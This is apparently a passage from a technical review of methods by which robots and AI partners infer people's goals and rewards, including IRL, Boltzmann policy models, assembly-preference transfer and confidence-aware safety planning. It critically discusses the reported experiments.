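The learned rewards look sensible. Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. The reward favoured walking forward over waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they walked in six. This is what we would expect if people wanted to cross and waited only because of the traffic. A cloned policy would reproduce the waiting without separating it from the wish to cross. But there is no true reward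 to compare the learned one with. Kim and colleagues treat it as a description of a person within one environment and do not test it under different dynamics.

### Predicting a teammate's habits in Overcooked

Both road tasks were solo. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tested predictions of teamwork on games of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues had recorded from pairs of people. Each game lasted about three minutes, and the tests covered three kitchen layouts.

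Their method was given the reward for delivering soup, so it is not IRL, but it tests an assumption that most IRL methods rely on, the Boltzmann model of how people turn rewards into actions. If the reward is known, the model's predictions don't depend on a person's past actions. Suppose a partner can walk round the bench to the left or to the right, and both ways are equally long. The Boltzmann model gives each way a probability of 0.50, even after the partner has gone left twenty times. People have habits, and a robot that ignores those habits will keep getting in their way.

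Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate actions:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$. A person is likely to have a policy with high $J(\pi)$ and keeps it throughout the game. Each action is therefore evidence about which policy the person has, and the robot can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule while it watches.

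The result also depends on how the probability is spread over policies before the reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan use a prior with a parameter $\alpha$, and a small $\alpha$ means that people tend to do the same thing whenever they are in the same state. In the bench example, both ways earn the same reward, so only this prior matters. The predicted probability of going left after $n$ trips to the left and none to the right is

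$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{n+\alpha}{n+2\alpha}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, the predicted probability that the partner goes left is 0.50 before the first trip, 0.86 after one trip to the left and 0.92 after two. If the left-hand route were longer, the probability would start below 0.50, and the robot would need to observe more trips before it predicted that the partner would go left.

A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train two neural networks, neither of them on human play. The first takes the state and a string of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Each string produces a different policy. They train this network to produce policies that earn high rewards and differ widely from one another. They then simulate a game with each of 50,000 such policies and train the second network on these games to predict the next action from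 the game so far.

On the recorded games, this method predicted people's next actions nearly as well as a cloned policy trained on other people's games on the same layout. An ordinary Boltzmann model with the same reward did no better than random guessing on any of the three layouts, and neither did a policy trained by reinforcement learning to play with a copy of itself.

The Boltzmann model failed partly because of how the researchers set its rationality parameter. They chose the value that worked best for simulated players in the game, rather than fitting it to people. With the parameter at zero, the model is the same as random guessing, so fitting the parameter to enough recordings should make the model at least as good as random guessing. The researchers used the same value for their own method, so the comparison between the two is reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how well a Boltzmann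 model can do at its best.

Inactivity is a problem in Overcooked, as it is on the highway. The player stays put in most of the recorded steps, so a predictor can score well by expecting that. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore scored the methods again without those steps. The Boltzmann model did better on this test, but their method and cloning still beat it. Their method had a similar NLL to cloning but slightly lower accuracy.

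Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour. This is slightly too strong, because Skalse and Abate proved that the model still recovers a reward whose best policies are correct if people take the best action most often in every state. The model can fail when people have consistently bad habits. For example, if a partner always takes a longer route than necessary, the model will infer that the partner prefers that route. Laidlaw and Dragan expect IRL with their own model to infer rewards better, but they leave testing this to later work.

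They also used the predictions to train AI players, which they paired with a simulated human partner cloned from recordings. These players did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model and almost as well as those trained with a cloned human model. Surprisingly, giving them a memory of the partner's earlier actions in the game made little difference, even though memory makes the predictions good. The researchers suspect that players with memory are hard to train.

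### Predicting the next victim in search and rescue

History also helps predict behaviour in search and rescue. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, predicted what people would do in a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft. They aimed to help AI systems understand human teammates, but each person in the recordings worked alone.

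A player had ten minutes to find and treat 34 victims. Ten of them, shown as yellow blocks, were badly hurt. Each took 15 seconds to treat and was worth 30 points, but died after five minutes. The other 24 were green, and each took 7.5 seconds to treat and was worth 10 points. Some players went for the yellow victims first, while others treated whoever they came across.

The method predicts which victim or doorway the player is heading for and whether the next victim they treat will be yellow or green. It is a neural network trained by supervised learning, so it is not IRL either. One part of the network receives the change in the player's distance to each possible goal over their last six moves. A second part receives a table of the rooms the player has visited and the victims still waiting in each.

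The researchers had 66 recorded missions at each of three difficulty levels. They divided the missions into six groups, trained on five and tested on the sixth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The baseline in the table below uses the distances and the player's current room but not the history.

| Accuracy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal, without history | 0.653 | 0.641 | 0.625 |
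| Current goal, with history | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.678 |
| Next type of victim, without history | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Next type of victim, with history | 0.901 | 0.880 | 0.888 |

History improves predictions of the next victim far more than predictions of the current goal, probably because the victims a player has walked past show which ones they want to treat, while the last six moves already indicate where they are heading. In one example, a player had treated the only yellow victim in a room and left two green ones behind. In the next room, the network gave a probability of about 0.9 that the next victim the player treated would be yellow. It also rated the doorway as the player's most likely current goal, even though green victims were nearby, and the player did leave.

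Each person played each level once. If the researchers trained a separate network for each level, as their results suggest, then every test mission came from someone who was not in that network's training data. Testing on new people in this way would be harder than the road tasks' test on new episodes. The building was the same in every level, and only the rubble and the victims' positions changed.

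Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal did not compare their network with IRL, which they argue is too slow for real-time use in such a complex task. IRL could naturally represent a player's strategy as a higher reward for yellow victims than for green ones, but it would then have to plan routes through the building to turn that preference into a prediction. They also don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common type of victim, so it's hard to tell how much of the network's accuracy of 0.88 to 0.90 comes from modelling individual players.

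### Routes for millions of drivers

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred people's route preferences from hundreds of millions of recorded trips, on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. To their knowledge, this was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

At that scale, planning afresh for every candidate reward takes a huge amount of computation. Barnes and colleagues identify a trade-off: planners that always return one best route need little computation, while policies that assign probabilities to alternatives need much more but cope better with imperfect data. The planning horizon in their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, sets the balance between the two. This horizon is the same in every state, whereas the foresight in Kim and colleagues' model changes with the state.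 Kim and colleagues report that a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one.

The method improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. This is good evidence that IRL can learn useful preferences from ordinary people's behaviour. The improvement isn't directly comparable with top-1 accuracy or with the 78.8% of shared distance in the taxi study, because a recommended route can be better without matching the next turn that a particular driver makes. The result also concerns individuals choosing routes. Drivers affect each other through traffic, but they don't wait to see what the route planner does before they turn, as a partner at a workbench might.

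### When inferring a reward should beat cloning

IRL should do better than behavioural cloning when there is little data. A reward with a few weights can predict behaviour in states that the recordings never covered, because the same weights apply everywhere. Suppose a robot has learned that its partner gets 2 more units of reward from fetching a leg than from fetching the shelf when both are equally close, and loses 1 unit for each extra metre walked. With a rationality parameter of 1, the predicted probability that the partner fetches the leg first is 0.88 when both are equally close and 0.27 when the leg is three metres further away than the shelf. A cloned policy with no recordings of the second arrangement can only extrapolate from the arrangements in its training data.

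This advantage comes from the small number of weights. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that inferring a reward with a very flexible model amounts to imitation learning and needs as much data as behaviour cloning.

Of these studies, their Overcooked test comes closest to a comparison with little data. The researchers gave a model the right reward and a single game of about three minutes, and it predicted people almost as well as cloning trained on many games. This shows how useful it is to know a person's goal, but not how quickly a robot can infer it. The road tasks don't test this either, because each person's models learned from dozens of episodes, including a median of 8,275 recorded steps per person on the highway. Fitting the foresight model also took up to 75 hours of computing per person on the crossing task, so a robot could not use it to model a new partner in an afternoon.

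The usual argument for IRL is that rewards transfer better than policies when the task changes, and Laidlaw and Dragan cite a 2021 paper by Sun, Jia and Dragan to support it. For a new kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan's own method would need a simulator and more computing, but no new recordings. However, they trained and tested the cloned policy on the same layout each time, so they didn't measure how badly it would do on a different one. Route planning depends on a milder form of transfer, because drivers travel to different destinations on the same roads. A preference for motorways can help predict a trip to a place that nobody in the recordings visited.

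In the road-task training run described earlier, cloning's lead over the foresight model in top-1 accuracy shrank from 5.7 percentage points on the training episodes to 3.8 on the held-out ones. Its lead over standard AIRL shrank from 19.5 points to 14.4. Cloning therefore lost more accuracy than the IRL models did on unfamiliar streets, but it remained ahead. The held-out streets had the same rules, controls and kinds of car, so the run did not test whether a bigger change would put IRL ahead.

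None of these four studies fits an inferred reward and a cloned policy to the same people, changes the task, and compares how well the two predict the next action. Researchers could do this with a fairly simple test: record people assembling tables at one bench, move the bins, and score both predictors on the first few tables each person builds afterwards. They would need to include an IRL method that maximises the likelihood of people's actions, because poor probabilities from adversarial training could hide any benefit of knowing the reward. They would also need to report separate scores for the moments when people do something other than wait.

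## Live experiments with people and robots

In a live experiment, the robot acts on its predictions, and its actions can change what its partner does. This can't happen when the robot predicts recorded behaviour. Suppose partners at the bench, left alone, would fit a leg next 60% of the time, and the robot always predicts a leg. If the robot only watches, it is right 60% of the time. If it holds out a leg, some partners who were about to fetch the shelf will take the leg because it is there. The robot may then be right 80% of the time without having learned anything about them.

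Conversely, if the partner responds to the robot picking up a leg by fetching the shelf, as in the earlier example, the robot's prediction counts as an error even though the team has divided the work sensibly. Accuracy in a live experiment therefore means little unless the researchers also report how well the team did and compare its results with those of a team whose robot makes no predictions or makes them differently.

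The assembly experiments below use IRL to infer people's preferences. Most of the later experiments, which deal with mistaken beliefs and changing goals, infer a person's goal with other methods.

### Preferences learned from a short task

Someone assembling a one-off product, such as a satellite, can't first show the robot how they like to assemble it. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) therefore had people do a short assembly task first. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL to infer each person's preferences from the short task, then used those preferences to predict the order in which that person would build a model aeroplane.

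The short task has six actions and 175 states, and the aeroplane task has eight actions and 3,324 states. The reward carries over because it is a weighted sum of six features that make sense in both tasks, covering physical effort, mental effort, and keeping the same tool or part. The researchers computed the feature values from each participant's ratings of the effort of every operation. If someone leaves the tiring operations until last in the short task, the robot predicts that they will do the same in the aeroplane task.

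Preferences can change between tasks, so the robot refits the weights whenever it predicts an action wrongly. Because it has seen only the beginning of the assembly at that point, it completes the observed sequence of actions many times by following its current policy, then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the completed sequences.

Suppose a table takes ten actions, with nine transitions between them, and the current weights predict that the partner will keep the same tool in all nine. The partner keeps it in only one of the first three. The imagined completions keep it in the other six, so the robot refits the weights to match a rate of seven in nine. If it used only the three observed transitions, it would refit them to match one in three. The completions prevent two surprises from erasing what the robot learned in the short task.

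Refitting the weights can't help if the partner cares about something that none of the features describes. When a partner takes an action more than three steps before or after the robot expected it, the robot shows a list of further features and asks which one matters. The partner can choose one or none. If the partner chooses one, the robot adds it and refits the weights.

In simulations with 20 artificial users, learning from the short task gave an accuracy of 0.73 when the users' preferences stayed the same, compared with 0.69 from random starting weights. When the preferences reversed, updating raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69.

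### The aeroplane experiment

Eighteen graduate students did the short task once and then built the aeroplane twice, once with each of two versions of the robot, in balanced order. The reactive robot stayed still until the participant had selected the next parts on a screen. The proactive robot predicted the next action, reached for the parts and pre-selected them on the screen, and the participant confirmed the delivery or chose other parts. After a wrong prediction, the robot had to return to its starting position before reaching again, which took extra time, but it never delivered the wrong part.

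| Average over 18 people | Reactive robot | Proactive robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting (seconds) | 183.6 | 174.3 | < 0.001 |
| Fluency of the teamwork (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.72 | 0.053 |
| Robot's contribution (1–7) | 3.33 | 4.20 | 0.021 |
| Robot's intelligence (1–7) | 3.42 | 5.44 | 0.001 |

People waited only about nine seconds less with the proactive robot, a 5% reduction in waiting time. The total times of 588 and 593 seconds did not differ significantly, which Nemlekar and colleagues attribute to large differences in how fast people assembled the parts. Trust did not differ significantly either, probably because the confirmation step prevented both robots from delivering the wrong item. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the proactive robot.

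The saving was small partly because the robot was designed to reach for the parts early but deliver them only after the participant confirmed. Even a perfect prediction could therefore remove only some of the wait. The higher intelligence score is less informative because two of its three questions were about whether the robot understood the participant's preferred sequence and anticipated their actions, and a robot that makes no predictions can hardly score well on those.

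The researchers calculated prediction accuracy afterwards, by running three versions of the method on the recorded sequences:

| Starting weights | Updated after errors? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the short task | Yes | 0.818 |
| Random | Yes | 0.792 |
| From the short task | No | 0.769 |

Updating added about five percentage points (p = 0.015), while the short task added fewer than three (p = 0.048). A robot that started with random weights and updated them did at least as well as one that learned its weights from the short task and kept them fixed. The study doesn't compare the method with behaviour cloning or with predicting the same order for everybody, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.818 depends on inferring each person's reward.

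The experiment also made people easier to predict than they would be at work, because participants practised every action, planned their preferred order in advance, and then followed the plan. Planning ahead should have limited the robot's influence on them, though perhaps not entirely. Some participants said the highlighted prediction saved them from remembering the next action. A participant who did what the screen showed would have made the prediction come true, and this may have happened in some of the sequences recorded with the proactive robot.

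Asking about a missing feature had a larger effect. In the main study, the reward left out how much space the parts took up. Seven participants said they had considered this, but it changed the order enough to trigger the robot's question for only four. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with ten new people. They removed the feature for keeping the same part from the robot's model and let participants hold on to their tools, so that more of them would care about parts.

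Both robots in the follow-up were proactive, but only one could ask about missing features. Its accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the other (p = 0.006). The design favoured the robot that could ask, because the researchers had removed a feature they expected to matter and listed it among the possible answers. Even so, the gain was several times the gain from the short task. In the simulations, however, a robot that added features whether or not its predictions had gone badly wrong became less accurate.

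### Choosing what to learn from

The researchers designed the first short task by hand. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) had a computer generate and score hundreds of candidate tasks. They again used maximum-entropy IRL to learn human preferences.

A short task reveals nothing if everybody does it the same way. The first score therefore groups all possible reward weights by the behaviour they would produce in the short task and measures the entropy of the groups. The score is 0 bits if all weights lead to the same behaviour and 2 bits if they fall into four equally large groups.

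The second score is the probability that a weight that fits the person's behaviour in the short task also correctly predicts their behaviour in the long one. Suppose the weight is a single number from 0 to 1 that describes how much a partner prefers keeping the same part to keeping the same tool, and all values are equally likely. In the long task, everyone below 0.5 works in one order and everyone above it in another.

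A short task that also separates people at 0.5 reveals only 1 bit, but it lets the robot predict the long task perfectly. A short task that separates them at 0.3 and 0.7 reveals 1.57 bits, but the robot still has to guess for the 40% of people in the middle group, so the task's second score is 0.8. The robot only has to resolve the ambiguities that affect its later predictions. In the researchers' simulations, a short task with two actions also gave better predictions for one long task than a more informative task with four.

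They tested the first score online, with 22 people who played a satellite-assembly game of 14 actions. After the best-scoring short task, the method predicted 42% of people's actions correctly, compared with 36% after the worst-scoring one (p = 0.048). The worst task forced everybody to work in the same order, so it revealed nothing about them. Many participants also worked inconsistently or changed their preferences between tasks.

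For the second score, 19 students built a model aeroplane in 17 actions while a robot arm brought the parts they requested. Accuracy was 0.81 after a high-scoring short task and 0.75 after a low-scoring one (p = 0.020). In the low-scoring task, all actions that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot couldn't learn whether a person preferred to keep using the same tool or the same part. The researchers again calculated the predictions afterwards, so the robot did not act on them and the study could not measure their effect on the team.

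An informative short task raised accuracy by six points in each experiment, so most of the correct predictions did not depend on it. Some of them were probably correct because an aeroplane's parts can be assembled in only a limited number of orders. In the simulations, Nemlekar and colleagues found that such constraints kept accuracy high even when the short task was uninformative.

Chen, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Task Constraint-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report an extreme case in which a robot correctly predicted a person's every move. The person gave three demonstrations of placing coloured parts and matching fasteners on a two-by-two grid. The robot first learned the fixed rules, such as which fastener fits which part, which colour belongs where, and which hand the person uses. These rules reduced the number of possible states on a four-by-three grid from about $7 \times 10^{25}$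 to 24,564. Maximum-entropy IRL then learned weights for working habits, such as filling the grid row by row, and the robot applied the same weights to larger grids.

Chen, Wang and Jia tested four working orders and two hand preferences on two-by-five and four-by-three grids. After the person's first two moves, the robot predicted the location of each remaining move. All 144 predictions were correct, whereas guessing at random among the empty locations would be right about a third of the time. But when someone fills a grid row by row, the first two moves reveal most of the sequence, so a simple rule that continued the row might have done as well.

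The robot also handed over the part and the tool for the location it had predicted, which gave the person little reason to work anywhere else. The paper compares problem size and computing time with those of ordinary IRL, but not accuracy. It doesn't report the number of participants or any measure of how well the team worked.

### What each partner can do

In the assembly experiments, the robot assumed that its partner could do every job. Lee and colleagues dropped this assumption in their shopping experiment, where a robot used IRL to infer its partner's list.

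Each list had eight or nine items, and the robot and the person each had six moves per round, so neither could finish a list alone. The person could not pick up bottles of a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Half the yellow cups had faults that the person could not see. The person had a 50% chance of picking a good one, and the robot had an 80% chance.

The robot tracked the person's abilities and what the person believed about the robot's abilities. It received an extra reward for correcting those beliefs, and it could use a move to show a limitation, for example by hovering over the sweets without picking them up. The comparison robot inferred the shopping list but did not model capabilities or receive the extra reward.

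Fourteen people worked with each robot for five rounds. The researchers excluded four of the 28 participants, who had said in the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the bottle, even though the participants could not pick it up at all. Among the remaining 24, teams with the capability model earned significantly more reward over the last three rounds (p = 0.002), though the fourth was the only round with a significant difference by itself. Participants in those teams also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.037).

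The result is good evidence that modelling capabilities helps a team, but weaker evidence about inferring intent. The robots differed in both what they inferred and whether they tried to teach, so either difference could explain the higher reward. Participants' ratings of how well the robot inferred their intentions did not differ significantly. Lee and colleagues measured how accurately the robot inferred the list only in simulation, where the capability model improved accuracy. They don't report how often either robot correctly predicted the person's next move.

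### What people think the AI is trying to do

A person also tries to predict the robot. If the robot sets off towards the shelf, the person may conclude that it will fit the shelf, and fetch the legs instead. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built AI partners that account for such beliefs. They used behaviour cloning and Bayesian goal inference instead of IRL, and tested the partners in an online game without a physical robot.

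A person and an AI play the game on an eight-by-eight grid. They move at the same time and can see each other but can't communicate. Each has its own two goals, a star and a triangle. They score if both reach the same shape and get nothing if they reach different shapes or collide.

Yu and colleagues told 190 people which goal to reach and recorded 30 games from each. They trained a policy to imitate 152 of these players and tested it on 19 others. Given the goal, the policy correctly predicted 79.0% of their moves, compared with 44.6% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path.

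This probably makes people look less rational than they were, because a grid often has several equally short paths and players also had to avoid the AI. In a simpler one-player game on a different grid, the two figures were 84.2% and 71.3%.

The researchers then modelled what people believe about the AI's goal. They assumed that a person watches the AI's moves and updates by Bayes' rule, as if the AI behaved like another human player:

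$$B(g) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

$B(g)$ is the person's belief that the AI is heading for goal $g$, $\lambda(g)$ is that belief before the AI moves, and $\pi$ is the cloned human policy.

The belief model did not predict individual people's beliefs very well. In a separate test, 200 people watched recorded moves and guessed which of two goals the player was heading for. The belief model matched 57.6% of their guesses. A version that assumed players always take the shortest path matched 49.8%, which is no better than chance. People guessed the goal correctly only 59.4% of the time, so assuming they were always right predicted their answers better than either model. The belief model's log loss was 0.751, worse than the 0.693 from giving each goal a probability of one half.

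Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI could make its goal easier to recognize. They trained AI players with a bonus for moves that would lead the belief model to infer the right goal, and showed recordings to 300 people. People identified the goal about 55 to 60% of the time with ordinary AI players, significantly more often with players trained with the bonus, and most often when that training used the belief model with the cloned human policy.

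In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners, without being told which goal to choose. One AI had trained by playing with itself, one with the cloned human policy, and one with the belief model, a simulated person who also inferred the AI's goal. The other two had trained with a varied population of AI players. The AI trained with the belief model reached the same shape as its human partner significantly more often than the others did (p < 0.0001 against the one trained with the cloned human policy).

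Adding the belief model also improved predictions of people's moves in these games. The cloned policy predicted 61.2% of moves correctly when the researchers gave it a goal at random, and 73.2% when they used the belief model. Even a crude model of what a person believes about the AI can be useful if it helps predict which goal the person will choose.

The better team results came partly from the AI influencing its partner's choice, not only from better predictions. In one layout, the AI trained with the belief model moved upwards to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The AI that had learned by playing with itself moved downwards without showing its goal, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. In another layout, where most of the AI players waited for the person to commit, the two AIs did about equally well.

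An AI that expects its partner to follow such signals will do worse with someone who ignores them. Simulations on 10,000 layouts show the trade-off. The figures are average team scores:

| Simulated person | AI trained with cloned people | AI trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's moves | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.657 | 0.768 |

The human results suggest that enough people were in the second group for the belief model to help. However, the cloned policy and the belief model both stay fixed, while someone who has played a hundred games with the same AI may interpret its moves better than a newcomer.

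### Goals that change during the task

Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of all the partner's actions, which assumes that they all serve the same goal. If the partner changes plan halfway through, the early actions become misleading evidence. A simple remedy is to give recent actions more weight, but then the robot may discount earlier work that is still useful. For example, vegetables chopped for a salad are still useful if the partner decides to make a stew instead.

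In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to work out which of a person's earlier actions are still relevant. Their robot uses a classifier, rather than IRL, to estimate which of 30 recipes the person is making. It also has a large collection of action sequences that would complete each recipe.

The robot concludes that the goal has changed when the actions it has been tracking no longer fit any single recipe. It then looks for earlier actions that fit a recipe when combined with the latest one. It first drops the actions that are useful for the fewest recipes, because those are the least likely to serve the new goal.

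Suppose the partner at the workshop bench could be making a table, a stool or a bookcase. The partner fetches a screwdriver and some legs, and then a shelf. The legs fit the table and the stool, but the shelf fits only the bookcase, so the robot infers that the partner has changed plans. It drops the legs, keeps the screwdriver, and starts to help with the bookcase.

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next action will reveal more about their goal. It scores each action by the number of goals it would help, and prefers to take the high-scoring actions itself. At the start of the example, fetching the screwdriver scores three, the legs two and the shelf one. The robot fetches the screwdriver, which is useful for every goal, so the partner has to do something more specific. If they fetch the shelf, the robot knows the goal at once.

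Fetching the screwdriver helps whatever the partner is making. A robot that only tried to gain information might instead fetch the shelf to see how its partner reacted. It would learn something, but it would waste a step if the partner was making a stool.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, with simulated people who either kept to one recipe, switched once, or switched once and also made a mistake at 10% of steps. The main comparison was an earlier Bayesian method that allows for changing goals but relies on a short history and waits for an action that reveals the person's goal. When people kept to one recipe, both methods stopped making wrong predictions around the middle of the task. When people switched, the new method identified the right recipe sooner, was correct more often, and needed fewer extra steps to finish. A task without mistakes took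 28.7 steps on average.

The classifier identified 86.8% of the recipes in held-out sequences, but those sequences came from the same generator as the training data. The simulated people also took strict turns with the robot, never waited and never repeated an action. A real person might pause to see what the robot does next, or carry on with a step that the robot was about to take, and then the robot's choice would reveal less.

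The researchers tested the new method and an earlier one on a physical robot, with a member of their team as the partner. The person started a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait, performing the same actions and switching at the same moment with both methods. The new method detected the switch when the person put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. The earlier method did not detect the switch until the last step. The test shows that the system runs on a real robot, but it can't show whether people in general respond to the robot by revealing their goals, because the partner knew the script.

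### Goals that are not on a list

Even a list of thirty recipes may not include the dish a cook wants. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method that starts without a list. It is not IRL either. The person describes roughly what they want, such as a quick Italian dinner. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the description and the person's actions so far, and scores each one. It adds and removes dishes as the person continues.

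The person's words and actions each help the robot interpret the other. Someone who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast could want many dishes, but if they then fetch oats and fruit, the likely ones are fruit oatmeal and a parfait. The robot plans a few steps ahead and chooses actions that support the most plausible dishes and the stated preferences.

If several dishes remain plausible, the robot can ask a question. It does so when its uncertainty exceeds the cost of interrupting:

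$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\,\log n$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the robot's belief over the $n$ plausible goals, and $C(t)$ is the cost of a question. The cost is highest just after the robot asks a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.5 over ten steps, and the robot gives three dishes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is then 86% of the maximum for three dishes. Two steps after the last question, the cost is 0.90 and the robot stays silent. After three steps, the cost is 0.85 and it asks.

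The robot chooses the question that it expects to reduce the entropy most, but it simplifies the calculation by treating all answers as equally likely. Suppose it gives each of two kinds of porridge a probability of 0.45 and a chilled parfait 0.10. If it asks whether the dish should be warm or chilled, the answer will usually be "warm", which leaves both porridges. The expected reduction in entropy is therefore 0.33, but the robot calculates 0.60 because it treats the two answers as equally likely. As a result, it may ask this question when one about the porridges would reduce the entropy more.

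Ghose and colleagues compared BALI with versions that used only language or only actions, and with an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue. They report that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes and gave more stable predictions of the person's goal in collaborative cooking. The experiments were simulations with proof-of-concept trials on a real robot. Like the study of changing goals, they therefore provide more evidence about whether the method works than about how ordinary people would behave with it.

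A robot can also ask its partner about a goal that it can't infer in time by watching. Two pasta dishes that differ only in their sauce start with the same steps, so no method can tell them apart from those steps alone, whether it infers a reward or picks from a list. But a partner can't always answer. In their study of changing goals, Ghose and colleagues describe a mason on a noisy building site who switches from laying bricks to putting up drywall when it starts to rain. Because of the ear protection and the running machines, the mason can't tell the robot about the new plan, so the robot has to notice that the mason is now reaching for drywall screws instead of bricks.

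## Acting on uncertain predictions in a team

Once a robot has predicted its partner's next move, it has to decide whether to act on the prediction. Fetching a part early saves time if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the robot has to take the part back while the person waits. The decision depends on the size of these gains and losses and on how likely the prediction is to be right.

### When a prediction is worth acting on

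Suppose a correct action saves $s$ seconds compared with waiting, and a wrong one costs $c$ seconds. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, acting on it saves on average

$$p\,s - (1-p)\,c$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{s+c}$$

With $s = 4$ and $c = 12$, the threshold is 0.75. In the earlier example with two intents, the robot predicted another reach for a leg with probability 0.74 after seeing one reach and 0.83 after seeing two. It should therefore wait after the first reach and fetch a leg after the second. Fetching at that point saves about 1.3 seconds on average. If a wrong fetch wasted more than 30 seconds, the robot should never fetch anything early, because the probability it predicts can't exceed 0.88.

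The rule needs calibrated probabilities, so predictions given a probability of 0.8 must come true 80% of the time. Suppose easy and hard situations are equally common, and a predictor is right 98% of the time in easy ones and 66% in hard ones, or 82% overall. A robot that always acts saves an average of 1.12 seconds per step. If the predictor correctly reports 0.98 and 0.66, the robot can act only in easy situations and save an average of 1.84 seconds per step, although the predictor is no more accurate. If the predictor instead reports 0.95 in hard situations, the robot also acts there and loses an average of 1.44 seconds each time. Overconfident predictions like those of adversarial IRL on the road tasks would cause such losses.

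Acting on predictions further ahead is riskier. The robot in the aeroplane experiment predicted about 82% of actions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would predict the next two actions correctly with probability $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$, and the next five with probability $0.82^5 \approx 0.37$. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it could act on a prediction of the next action, but not on a plan that works only if the next two predictions are both right.

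The figure changes a lot if the errors aren't independent. If the robot predicts 82% of people perfectly and always misreads the rest, it gets five predictions in a row right with probability 0.82. If it never makes more than one error in any run of five, the probability is only 0.10. Average accuracy is 82% in both cases, so researchers need to measure accuracy over whole sequences. A robot that fetches one part at a time can revise its forecast after every step. It needs a long run of correct predictions only before doing something it can't easily undo, such as mixing glue.

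### Noticing that the model has stopped working

A well-calibrated predictor can become overconfident when the partner does something its model doesn't cover. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by treating the rationality parameter $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. Someone with a low value may still be acting rationally, for example by walking around a spill that the robot can't see.

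The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta, \theta)\; b_t(\beta)$$

Suppose the robot is certain that its partner wants to fit the legs first, so that reaching for a leg has value 2 and reaching for the shelf has value 0. It assigns equal probability to $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and therefore predicts a reach for a leg with probability 0.77. If the partner reaches for the shelf instead, the probability that $\beta$ is 0.1 rises to 0.99. This one observation lowers the predicted probability of a reach for a leg to 0.55, from just above the threshold for acting to well below it.

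Under Bayes' rule alone, the partner would have to reach for a leg nine times before the predicted probability rose above 0.75 again. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift slowly back towards equal probabilities between observations, so that old surprising actions affect it less.

A lower $\beta$ spreads the robot's forecast of where a person will walk over a wider area. The researchers tested this with a small quadcopter that had to cross a room without hitting a person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter, which rejected any path point with a collision probability above 1%. They compared inferring $\beta$ with fixing it at 0.05 or 10.

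All three versions did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew. When people had to walk round a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the version that inferred $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal that the robot didn't know about, the distances were similar but inferring $\beta$ saved several seconds.

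The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds because, to save computing time, the planner uses the highest collision probability at any one moment as its estimate for the whole path. If a path carried independent risks of 1% at five moments, the total would be 4.9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic but expect frequent replanning to compensate. The robot also gets no better at predicting where the person is going. It only detects when its predictions are unreliable, which is enough for keeping out of someone's way but not for fetching the right part.

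The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its robot infers how rational the person appears and how the person and robot influence each other, then uses this to narrow the range of human actions it has to guard against. On real traffic data, this safety check was less cautious than traditional ones.

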